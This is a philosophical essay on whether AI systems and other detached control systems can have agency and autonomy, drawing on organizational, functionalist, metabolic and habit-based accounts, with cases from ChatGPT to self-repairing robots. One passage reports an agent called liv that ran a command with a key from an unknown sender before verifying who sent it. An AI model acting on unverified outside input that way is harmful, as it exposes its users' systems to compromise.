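Suppose a program controls the temperature of a data centre. It reads the temperature near each group of servers, adjusts the pumps and fans, and chooses which machines to slow down when electricity is short. If the program runs on a server in the same building, bad decisions could overheat that server and stop the program. Unlike a thermostat, it therefore has something at stake, because it can keep running only if it does its job.

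Bich and colleagues distinguish this kind of feedback from closure, because a feedback loop may need only one constraint, which can exist without the loop. The cooling program falls between feedback and closure. The program depends on the loop to keep running on that server, but the loop does not make the program, the server or the pumps. If the server burns out, an engineer can install another copy of the program on a different one.

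The program maintains a temperature and helps the staff maintain a building. It maintains itself only because it runs in that building. If the engineers moved it to a server in another city, it could do the work just as well, but the work would no longer affect its survival. It would then be like the controller whose energy store someone else kept full.

Making the program more intelligent would not change this. A language model that planned repairs and ordered spare parts would control more of its surroundings, and more of its decisions might affect whether it kept running. But as long as people and factories made and installed the parts, the system that maintained the model would include them.

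### Models that help to build their successors

AI systems also increasingly contribute to their own production by helping to make later models. Barandiaran and Almendros describe several methods. In distillation, a large model writes examples from which a smaller one learns. The company DeepSeek produced about 800,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning for this purpose, about ten times as many as in an earlier hand-labelled collection. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train it on the revised answers. A second model, trained to judge answers by those principles, guides further training.

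A model that can write millions of lines of code can also help with the software used to train AI models. It might do much of the work of developing new models by designing experiments, running them and choosing which changes to keep.

This is still a chain, not a closed loop. If model A helps make model B, B depends on A but not the other way around. Making B does not change A's weights, and the company may stop running A once B is available. Producing a line of models this way resembles reproduction more than self-maintenance.

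Constitutional AI looks more like a loop, because the model's answers help change its own weights. But the weights would not decay without this training, which alters the model instead of preserving it. People decide when the process starts, what principles it follows and when it ends.

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) object more generally that an AI system cannot maintain itself, reproduce or make its own hardware. A dividing bacterium makes all of each new cell, whereas a model that trains a successor contributes text and code to a process that also needs chips, buildings and electricity. They conclude that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to its makers.

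The objection about hardware depends on the present division of labour, which could change. If AI systems ran the mines, chip factories, power stations and data centres that produced and maintained them, the whole system might achieve closure. Each model would then meet the condition that has so far been hardest for AI to meet. But the self-maintaining system would be an entire industry, and each model would be one of its parts, as an enzyme is part of a cell.

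Soto and Sonnenschein would probably still object, because they think agency cannot be separated from the materials of living things. A hammer can be made of many materials and still drive nails, but on their view an organism's functions depend on the particular molecules it contains. This requirement is much stronger than any in *Defining Agency*.

### AI as part of a company

An AI company may be a better candidate than a data centre for a self-maintaining whole. It trains models and sells access to them, then uses the income to pay staff, buy electricity and train more models. Suppose one of these models tracks demand and switches computers between serving customers and training. If demand falls, it might also delay a purchase and keep the company solvent.

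This model could meet all five conditions. The company produces it, its activity does not depend on how fast the company trains new models, and a change in the market triggers it. It also switches the company between ways of operating that help the company survive. If the company counts as an organism for this purpose, the model is one of its regulatory subsystems.

It is doubtful whether a company counts. It replaces its staff and equipment and can fail if it stops doing so, but it relies on people who maintain themselves in other ways and may belong to several organizations at once. Soto and Sonnenschein give ecosystems as an example of complex systems that contain agents but are not agents themselves, and a company could be another. A similar doubt applies to a society that uses AI to manage its electricity supply or hospitals.

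Even if a company has closure, that alone would not make it an agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes closure as the basis of biological agency, but not as agency itself. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, the company would also have to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings according to norms that arise from its own organization.

None of this would make the model an agent either. CheY is a protein that helps steer a bacterium, but the bacterium is the agent. Likewise, if the company goes bankrupt, it has failed by its own standard. The model may have contributed, but another company could buy its weights and run it the next day.

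An animal's nervous system maintains the animal it is part of, and members of the San Sebastián school call that animal the agent. Like the company's model, the nervous system does not maintain a separate self, but it is harder to remove. People can copy a model, sell it or put it to work for a competitor, whereas a brain on a machine lasts for hours at best, and only while the machine does much of a body's work.

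### ChatGPT and the conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions for agency from *Defining Agency* to ChatGPT. They found that it failed two and partly failed the third, interactional asymmetry.

ChatGPT does not meet the requirement of individuality because its activity does not produce or sustain the system. People maintain it, and the hardware is unaffected by what the model calculates or whether it calculates at all. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say whether the individual would be the weights, the text passing through them or the computer running the model.

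Later agents have made it harder to say what counts as one individual. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents all ran the same model and shared a database. One could count a thousand individuals, one team or one model, and nothing in the system's own upkeep determines which count is right, whereas a cell defines itself as an individual by making its own boundary.

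On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT runs no risk of breaking down if it performs badly, and that its developers chose the measure of error used in training. They describe its output as "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and as "purpose-bound", because further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. But they think it does not care whether it achieves anything. As evidence, they point out that a language model can often find its own mistakes when asked, but does not notice them otherwise.

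That evidence has weakened. The software around an agent now routinely makes the model check its work, and a proof checker rejects a faulty step without human help. In OpenLife, an agent called liv accepted a password-like key from an unknown sender and ran a command with it before checking who the sender was. Afterwards, the agents kept a record of how far they trusted each contact and checked results themselves. But the larger argument does not depend on whether an agent notices mistakes, because a system can detect errors using a standard it was given, as a spelling checker does with a dictionary.

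Barandiaran and Almendros's remaining objection was that ChatGPT only reacts. A prompt starts it, and it produces one token after another until it stops. They already accepted in 2024 that feeding its output back to it and adding memory and tools could partly overcome this limitation.

By late 2026, AI agents had largely stopped depending on prompts to act. OpenAI's assistants start some tasks before anyone asks. In OpenLife, spontaneous messages came to outnumber replies, although the researchers counted any message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. A timer still activated the OpenLife agents, but animals have internal clocks too, and the agents could eventually reset their timers.

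An agent that changes how often it wakes based on its stored notes fits the equation for interactional asymmetry quite closely, because its own state changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. The reactivity that Barandiaran and Almendros observed was therefore mostly a result of how people used language models in 2023, while the lack of self-production follows from how people build and run them.

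Barandiaran and Almendros deny that ChatGPT is an agent and call it an "interlocutor automaton", a kind of library that can talk. They still think it matters, because a person who writes with a language model may form intentions partly through its suggestions, so that it affects the person's agency more deeply than an ordinary tool does. The term "interlocutor automaton" fits a conversation better than 11 days of work on a proof.

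### Fixed objectives and predictive gaps

Others have recently also concluded that AI systems are not agents, but for partly different reasons. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, start with three criteria from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders: an agent must interact with its environment, act without constant direction, and change its behaviour through experience. Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI falls short because it works within objectives and data that people have fixed, and cannot adapt to new situations by itself.

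The claim about adaptation no longer holds for agents with memory, because their notes change what they do even though their weights stay the same. The OpenLife agents do well if judged by the three criteria alone.

The claim about objectives is harder to dismiss. Formosa and colleagues say that fully autonomous people can examine and change their values, and they compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values others have imposed on them. An OpenLife agent can rewrite the file that describes its values. But the researchers gave it that file and encouraged it to make changes, and training still determines how the model evaluates different versions. Upbringing also shapes how people judge their own values, so this difference may be one of degree.

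Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for agency in how a system organizes itself. They require a loop in which the system compresses its many small-scale details into a few large-scale variables, which then limit what the details can do. They describe two gaps that can arise around this loop. The internal gap is between the state the system anticipates and the state that occurs. The external gap is between the system's dynamics and an observer's model of them.

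For example, *E. coli* turns down its genes for using oxygen when the temperature rises, because warming usually comes before a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response, so it was not a fixed rule.

Horibe and Suzuki accept that large language models have both halves of the loop: their layers compress text into more general features, and these features guide what comes next. A steam engine's governor controls the engine but compresses nothing, and a rolling stone does neither. Horibe and Suzuki still deny that language models are agents, because designers shaped the models' dynamics to match an objective chosen from outside. They call this structural self-organization, whereas a bacterium's organization is teleological, or directed at an end of its own.

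The gap between an observer's model and a system's behavior contributes little to this argument. Horibe and Suzuki say that even if the model matched the system perfectly, the system's agency would still depend on how its dynamics arose. Prediction error, however large or small, would not make a language model an agent or stop a bacterium from being one. The *E. coli* example is also awkward, because the bacteria changed by evolving over generations, and developers can likewise retrain a line of models when conditions change. To explain why only the bacteria count as agents, Horibe and Suzuki have to appeal to bacteria maintaining their own metabolism, which is the same reason the organizational account gives.

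### The functional case for agency

A functionalist can accept all the facts about how AI systems originate and are maintained, yet deny that these facts settle whether an AI system is an agent. Functionalism defines mental capacities by what a system's internal states do, so the system's material and history do not matter in themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate this with someone who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. A language model can draw the same inference and, if connected to a car's controls, could close the windows.

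One objection is that treating every output of a system as an action makes agency too easy to achieve. Being blown towards a bicycle, for example, is different from reaching for it. A good functional account therefore needs a stricter test of what counts as an action.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose one that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's actions and goals must always depend on its own accessible history, the range of things it can do, and its surroundings. Its actions and goals must also change these in turn. A cat that has learned to enjoy pushing mugs off tables meets this test. A Mars rover does not, in their view, because people decide whether and how it will explore.

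In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not yet agents. They suggested combining two existing designs, one that gave simulated characters a memory of their experiences and another that let a language model use scientific tools. Long-running agents now routinely combine memory and tools.

The OpenLife agents show how much an individual history might matter. After about ten weeks, sami's memory contained a network of 2,690 connected items. Sami and another agent, uro, ran on the same version of Claude, but sami mainly wrote essays while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Since they had the same weights, the difference must have come from their instructions, their experiences or chance, which the researchers did not separate. They found that the six agents' self-directed output became easier to tell apart over the first weeks, while their conversation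 on Discord stayed very similar.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also supports the case. An Anthropic researcher chose the goal, but Claude worked towards it for 11 days through thousands of smaller results. Employees also pursue goals set by others, and nobody concludes that they aren't acting. *Defining Agency* itself accepts norms of social origin, provided the individual has made them its own. A functionalist can say that a system makes a goal its own when the goal governs its plans, choice of methods and response to failure.

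Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that people treat agents differently from other things because they anticipate what an agent is likely to do and adjust to it. Someone working with an AI agent can predict its behavior far better from its goal, notes and tools than from its billions of weights. If the concept of agency is justified by its use in such predictions, there is also a good practical reason to apply it to present AI agents.

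The weakest point in this case is the agents' performance when nobody gives them a task. Masumori and colleagues found that a language model can solve assigned problems well but is much worse at finding and solving the problems that matter to its own survival. They attribute this partly to the design of their agents and partly to an internet that gives software few ways to earn money. But we would also expect this result if the model had learned to pursue goals mainly by working on other people's.

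A functionalist need not regard this as a failure of agency. A mathematician too absorbed in a proof to eat is still acting, perhaps at their best. Defenders of the organizational account can agree, but would add that the mathematician still has a body that needs food.

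## Whether a detached control system can be autonomous

Moreno and Etxeberria ended their 2005 paper on agency by asking whether people could build a machine organized like a living thing, in which building itself and acting on its environment belong together, and whether agency could instead rest on different principles. A controller that something else builds, powers and repairs does not build itself, so it can be an agent only if agency can rest on different principles.

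Three years later, in a paper with Jon Umerez, Moreno and colleagues saw no barrier in principle to building something like an organism. They wrote that if people ever brought about a truly autonomous system, its autonomy would matter more to us than its artificial origin. They saw design as the obstacle. If engineers specify everything about a machine and its actions leave its identity as they made it, the machine has no part in determining what it is. If its actions do change its identity, the result is no longer what the engineers designed. Moreno and colleagues therefore arrived at the same indirect approach as Di Paolo and Iizuka, in which engineers set up the conditions and let the machine form itself.

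Chemistry offers the most literal way to do this. Moreno and colleagues describe two approaches: stripping existing cells down to the fewest genes they can live with, and trying to assemble a cell from molecules. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute produced a bacterium with only 473 genes. They designed and synthesized its genome, but they had to put it into an existing bacterium, whose machinery then read it.

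Moreno and colleagues are more tentative about autonomy based on different principles. They accept that survival does not explain every motive of a complex animal, and they mention the proposal that sensing and moving might generate an autonomous organization of their own. They also criticize robotics for studying interaction without self-production, and most models of self-production for leaving out interaction.

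The question is difficult partly because "autonomous" has two uses, which Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) distinguish in *Autonomy*. Behavioural autonomy is a capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, regardless of who made or maintains the system. Roboticists use the word in this sense for a robot that carries its own battery and computer, and some have extended it to remotely controlled Mars explorers. Constitutive autonomy belongs to systems that produce their own identity, as cells do. Froese and colleagues think behavioural autonomy is so easy to achieve that the word may lose its meaning, whereas constitutive autonomy excludes nearly everything engineers build.

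Many detached controllers clearly have behavioural autonomy, and by definition none has constitutive autonomy. The dispute is about whether they can have interactive autonomy, which means that a system governs its interactions with the world by its own standards.

### The argument from norms

The case against a detached controller has four steps:

1. A system has interactive autonomy only if it has norms of its own.
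2. A system has norms of its own only if something is at stake for it, so that it stands to lose by failing to meet them.
3. Something is at stake for a system only if the system maintains itself.
4. A detached controller does not maintain itself.

If all four are true, a detached controller cannot have interactive autonomy, however well it performs.

The link between stakes and self-maintenance comes largely from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who considered a torpedo that detects a target and steers towards it. Feedback connects the torpedo's sensing to its movement, but Jonas denied that this was enough to give it a purpose. A feedback machine still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism has to keep going to exist, and Jonas thought that an organism's concern for itself came from this constant risk of ceasing to exist. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009)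 applies the argument to robots, distinguishing machines, which exist "by being", from organisms, which exist "by doing".

Froese and Ziemke argue that adding inputs to a robot does not give it needs. They discuss a robot from Domenico Parisi's work that receives two signals meant to represent hunger and thirst. The signals affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think only an observer gives them this meaning. An engineer could relabel "thirst" as "curiosity" and the robot would behave the same way. In their view, adding a value system only complicates the route from sensors to motors.

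Froese and Ziemke concede in a note that precarious existence does not logically guarantee a meaningful perspective. They defend linking the two because doing so makes the rest of their theory coherent. This modest defence leaves their argument open to challenge at several points.

A functionalist would reject the claim that norms apply to a system only if it has something to lose. A system can fall short of the goal that governs its plans, and it isn't obvious why it must also have something at stake. Defenders of the argument reply that a thermostat can fall short of its setting too. The functionalist then has to distinguish goals a system has from goals it only serves, perhaps by asking whether the system can weigh its goals against one another and give some up. This would make autonomy a matter of degree, and some programs would have more of it than some animals.

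The other opponents accept that norms require stakes but disagree about what kind of constitutive base can supply those stakes. A controller's constitutive base is the self-maintaining organization that produces and sustains it.

### Whether the base must be a metabolism

Jonas thought metabolism was the source of all value. Soto and Sonnenschein tie agency to the materials of living things, and they also point to history, since every organism descends from a long line of organisms that reproduced. People who hold this view accept all four steps of the argument and take "maintains itself" to mean "metabolizes".

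Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, agrees that this line of criticism has revealed important differences between organisms and existing robots, but thinks it goes too far. Its defenders draw conclusions about possible forms of agency from the forms we know, and Meincke argues that neither evidence nor the concept of agency justifies this inference.

Meincke has a strong case, because biologists have found a metabolism in each of the many agents they have examined. All known life descends from a common ancestor, though, so these agents are closer to one example than to millions of independent ones. They show that metabolism can support agency, but they provide little evidence about whether anything else could.

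Agency is harder to settle, because a defender of the self-maintenance requirement can deny that it rests on counting cases. Moreno and colleagues draw on the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman to argue that self-maintenance must involve matter and energy. A system needs constraints to turn a flow of energy into useful work, and it must do work to build those constraints. A cell completes this loop by spending energy to make the enzymes and membranes with which it captures more energy. A simulated cell does not, because the computer's power supply does not depend on what the simulation does.

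This explains why a cell has something at stake and a simulation of one may not. But Kauffman's reasoning doesn't depend on proteins or carbon. It would apply equally to a machine that used energy to rebuild the parts that gathered its energy, because the machine would complete the same cycle. So the best defence of the metabolic requirement supports a broader requirement that the base physically produce itself, by whatever means.

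By 1979, Varela had defined an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another and mark the system off as a unit, and he treated living cells as one kind of autonomous system. He also thought that if his account of life was right, people could in principle make living systems at will, and that whether they should was an ethical question. Froese and Ziemke likewise treat metabolism as one instance of a more general organization. People who take this view accept the argument against detached controllers but think engineers might one day remedy the detachment. Formosa and colleagues deny that present AI systems are agents, but they also leave open the possibility that future ones could be.

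Moreno (2018), in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes the simplest agent we know from the simplest that could exist, much as Meincke does. Moreno accepts that building agents may look like the better way to find the simplest possible one, but argues that builders still have to learn from how biology produced agents. Meincke could agree, since this is advice about method and does not show that every agent must metabolize.

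One difficulty for the broader view is deciding what counts as production. Since 1974, researchers have written programs in which simulated molecules form a membrane that keeps the simulated reactions together. Some hold that nothing inside a computer can be autopoietic, while others allow that a simulated system could be autonomous within its simulated world. If simulated production is enough, programmers can supply a base with a few lines of code, and having one no longer means much. If it isn't enough, the requirement concerns more than how processes depend on one another. Kauffman's circle is a good reason to add a physical condition, but adding one means giving up the idea that organization alone matters.

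### Habits as a base

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, reject the last step of the argument. They think a controller without a metabolism could still have something of its own to maintain, namely its habits. They reached this view partly because engineers have struggled to build machines that produce their own bodies. In 2003 Di Paolo had suggested instead building robots that could acquire a way of life, which became the idea of sensorimotor autonomy.

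For example, someone's habit of making coffee each morning gives the kettle and cup a significance they would not otherwise have, even though the body does not need coffee.

Kiverstein and colleagues hope this will solve a long-standing problem in AI. A robot with many stored facts has to work out which ones matter at the moment, and it cannot check them all. They argue that an agent with habits would rarely face this problem, because its history would already have made some features of a situation matter more than others.

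To describe such an agent mathematically, Kiverstein and colleagues use the free energy principle, the theory behind the experiment in which cultured neurons played Pong. The principle applies very widely, even to pendulums. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can fall into step, and the equations can describe each as predicting the other's motion. Since nobody thinks a pendulum has norms, they also require an agent to choose between courses of action by estimating how well the results would match its preferences and how much it would learn from them.

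They illustrate this with a simulated bacterium from work by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. Like *E. coli*, it either runs forward or tumbles. It tumbles as long as doing so provides useful information, and runs when it predicts rising concentrations of food. Kiverstein and colleagues regard it as a minimal example of an agent that regulates its own interactions, but they don't consider it biologically autonomous.

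The simulated bacterium chooses, but its choices can't harm it. Tschantz and colleagues gave it a preference for rising concentrations of food. If they had reversed the preference, the same method would have taken it away from the food with no ill effect, whereas a real bacterium with that preference would starve. The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects more generally to using this mathematics for living things. She argues that an organism keeps replacing its materials and has to keep producing its own boundary, while a modeller has to know what the system is before drawing a boundary around it. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the boundaries of many small processes could be linked so that the processes kept each other going and together produced the whole. They describe this as an informal sketch and leave the models to future work.

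In existing simulations of habits, the patterns can fade, but the simulated robots cannot detect when a habit is in danger. The idea that habits could be a basis for autonomy is therefore still a hypothesis about what someone might build. It would also exclude many present systems, such as language models with fixed weights, which do not need to practise their skills to keep them. Such a model can go a year without writing a sonnet and then write one as well as before.

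### Borrowing a base from people

A machine might also share the stakes of the people who use it. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) considers systems that are only partly alive, such as a person solving a problem with a smartphone. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person and a device form one cognitive system when they continually affect each other during a task. Tomczyk argues that this combined system can also be an autonomous agent, because it meets the conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

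It meets them because the person decides to use the phone, starts the activity and has a reason for it. Tomczyk accepts this but thinks it doesn't matter where in the system the initiative comes from, since the processes that carry out the task run through both person and phone. On this account, only *some part* of an autonomous system has to maintain itself. This changes the third step of the argument.

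Tomczyk also relies on observers being able to draw a system's boundaries in different places. When a cat pulls her kitten closer to keep it warm, the movement comes from the cat, so the kitten is not acting. But Fred Cummins, a cognitive scientist, pointed out that if someone treats the cat and kitten as one system, the movement comes from within that system. Being able to move the boundary helps Tomczyk's case for the person and phone, but it undermines the condition of individuality, which was not supposed to depend on an observer. If an observer may redraw the boundary to suit a question, a person who turns up the heating forms an agent with the thermostat.

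Groups are a more promising case, because a group can have norms that no member invented. Tomczyk borrows the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue. People in a queue have to wait their turn to be served, and this pressure comes from how they relate to one another. John Mingers, a systems theorist, objects that a group doesn't produce its members the way a cell produces its components. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann tried to avoid this problem by treating messages as the components of a social system, with each message giving rise to others. But Mingers complains that Luhmann never explains how people produce the messages.

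Tomczyk deliberately leaves wholly artificial systems aside, and the argument gives little support for treating them as agents. Even if a person and a phone together form an agent, the phone alone is not one. If the phone falls into a lake, the person can buy another and carry on.

Like the phone, a brain depends on a base that something else supplies, in its case the rest of the body. But the body also depends on the brain. An animal cannot replace its brain and carry on, whereas the phone's owner was alive before buying it and will probably outlive it. A machine would need the same mutual dependence with a living partner, and a device that anyone can replace does not have it.

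### A patient and a bacterium

Two kinds of living case put pressure on these views, because in each of them metabolism continues without the usual link to action.

A paralysed patient may be awake and able to communicate by moving their eyes, while a ventilator moves air in and out of their lungs, a dialysis machine cleans their blood, and nurses feed them through a tube. The patient's cells still make proteins and repair membranes, so on the metabolic view the patient has a metabolic base of their own, but their actions now do little to maintain it.

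This patient's present actions make almost no difference to their survival, yet they act autonomously when they refuse a treatment or dictate a letter to a friend. So if autonomy requires having something at stake, this can't mean that one's present actions must make a difference to one's survival. A defender of the argument could reply that the patient can still call for help when a tube comes loose, but it would be strange if the patient's autonomy depended on this.

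A better reply is that a controller must *belong to* a system that maintains itself, even when particular actions contribute nothing to its maintenance. The patient's brain developed in a body whose survival depended on what the brain did, and it still receives signals of pain and breathlessness from that body. This reply gives a sensible verdict but weakens the argument, which no longer explains autonomy by what the system stands to lose through each action. Its defenders therefore have to say why membership matters when the action would be the same without it. They could say that the patient's concerns developed during a life in which actions had consequences for the body. Autonomy would then depend partly on the history of the base, rather than only on its present state as the argument first claimed.

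If the patient then loses consciousness, metabolism continues with the same help as before, but the patient no longer governs any interaction with the world. A metabolic base is therefore not enough for interactive autonomy.

*Buchnera*, the bacterium that has lost most of its adaptive machinery, shows the same thing in a healthy organism. It has about 600 genes, compared with more than 4,000 in *E. coli*. It still builds itself, but its aphid host finds the food and keeps its surroundings steady. *Buchnera* is nearly the reverse of a detached controller, because it has its own base but depends on the aphid for most of the control.

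A metabolic base can survive with hardly any control of its own, but it does not follow that control can be autonomous without a metabolic base. Defenders of the metabolic view never claimed that metabolism was sufficient for autonomy, so neither *Buchnera* nor the unconscious patient refutes them.

In life support, a controller can also regulate a living body. For example, a program could measure the oxygen in a patient's blood and adjust the ventilator to match. It would do part of the brainstem's former job, and the patient might die if it failed. But if the patient died, the brainstem would die too, while the program would be unharmed and the hospital could use it for someone else.

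| Case | Produces its own base? | Has self-sustaining habits? | Governs its own dealings with the world? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awake patient on life support | Yes, with help | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious patient | Yes, with help | Not in use | No |
| *Buchnera* | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Simulated robot with habits | No | In a simplified form | Disputed |
| Program that runs a ventilator | No | No | Only on a functionalist view, if at all |

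### Machines with something to maintain

If a controller lacks autonomy because it has nothing to maintain, engineers could try giving it something to maintain. Their attempts so far have focused on the controller's goals, body or supply of parts.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) worked on goals in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In reinforcement learning, a designer normally decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin instead calculate it from the agent's internal state:

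- D = (Σ|h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)
- r = D before the action − D after it

Here h is an internal variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, and h* is its ideal value. The sum covers all such variables, and the constants n and m determine how heavily large deviations count. The drive, D, measures how far the agent is from its ideal state. The reward, r, is the amount by which an action reduces the drive.

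For a single variable with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deficit. A unit of food that reduces the deficit from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5. The same unit gives a reward of only 1 if it reduces the deficit from 1 to 0, and −1 if the agent was already full. Food is therefore worth more to a hungry agent without any extra rule.

Such an agent gives less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If D₀ is the drive at the start, the rewards add up to

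D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its drive low from then on. Seeking reward and keeping the internal state steady become the same task. Keramati and Gutkin meant this mainly as a theory of animals. It explains, for example, how a rat can learn to raise its body temperature before an expected dose of alcohol, which would lower it.

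Later researchers have applied the idea to more complex artificial agents. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues (2024) combined it with deep neural networks in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*. Their simulated agents learned to adapt their behaviour to their internal state, and one version learned to do so from images.

These agents have a much better model of need than Parisi's robot, because the same variables determine both what they want and how well they are doing. But they maintain a set of numbers, and like a simulated fly with an added energy level, they have needs only because of a programmer's rule. The programmer also chooses the ideal values, so if the ideal energy level were set to zero, the same equations would reward the agent for starving itself. An animal's brain can also develop a harmful target, as when a fever rises too high, but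 this doesn't change the temperature at which the animal's cells start to fail.

A physical robot with a battery would have one need that did not depend on such a rule, since its charge would fall as it moved. Jonas's contrast would still apply, because a robot with a flat battery stops, and someone can recharge it a year later.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose making robots deliberately vulnerable. Engineers often protect a robot by making it harder and stronger. Man and Damasio would instead use soft materials with sensors throughout, so that the robot could detect damage to itself and its controller would have to keep the body in a workable condition. They think such a robot might develop something like feelings, because they regard feelings as an organism's way of registering the state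 of its body.

A tear in a robot's skin is damage whatever its program records, so this proposal gives the controller something more substantial to protect than a number in memory. But vulnerability is not enough for self-maintenance, since a vase is vulnerable too. A soft robot that avoided heat and sharp edges would be *preserving* a body that people had made. To *maintain itself* in Jonas's sense, it would also have to do at least some of the rebuilding. Materials that heal after a cut would be a small step in that direction.

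In *Need is all you need*, Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven (2022) gave a neural network a form of vulnerability. The network classifies pictures of digits or clothes, and what it classifies can raise or lower its own learning rate, so a mistake can impair its ability to learn from later pictures. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the relation between pictures and labels kept changing, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. Vulnerability can evidently help a learner, but the researchers decided which pictures would help or harm the network, and it depended on them to keep the computer running.

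*Robot metabolism* (Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, 2025) addresses the supply of parts. Its robots are made of bars that lengthen and shorten, with magnetic connectors at the ends. The bars crawl by stretching and contracting, join into flat shapes, and then fold into three-dimensional ones. One robot, a tetrahedron, added another bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. The researchers think robots should be able to grow and repair themselves by taking parts from their surroundings or from other robots, and by shedding broken parts.

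This is "metabolism" only in a loose sense. An animal breaks its food down and builds its own molecules from the pieces, whereas these robots take in finished bars, each with its own motor and battery. The bars also don't depend on one another to stay intact, so if the tetrahedron came apart, people could store them and use them again.

| System | What it maintains | What people still supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
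| Agent with homeostatic rewards | Internal variables close to their ideal values | The variables, their ideal values, the computer and its power |
| Vulnerable soft robot (proposed) | An undamaged body | The body, its power and most repairs |
| Robot made of bars | Its shape, which it can also extend | Finished bars, energy and the plan of what to build |

Nobody has yet combined these approaches in a machine that has to rebuild itself to survive, but we can imagine a robot whose motors, joints and circuit boards all corrode within a few weeks, whether it uses them or not. The robot fetches new parts from a depot and fits them itself. Its arms replace the motors that move them, as well as the circuit board that runs its controller. If the controller planned these repairs badly, its board would soon fail and it would stop running.

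This robot could not stop and wait for someone to switch it on again, so Jonas's objection to the torpedo would not apply to it. Its parts would also come close to closure of constraints, since each would stay in working order only because the others kept renewing it. It would rely on parts from outside, but people also need to eat vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Soto and Sonnenschein would still exclude it because of its materials and its history. Someone who accepts any self-producing base would have to decide how much the depot matters. A motor is a much more finished product than an amino acid, and the factory that makes it does much of the production that a cell does for itself. The more of that production the robot took over, by winding its own coils or casting its own joints, the weaker this reason for excluding it would become.
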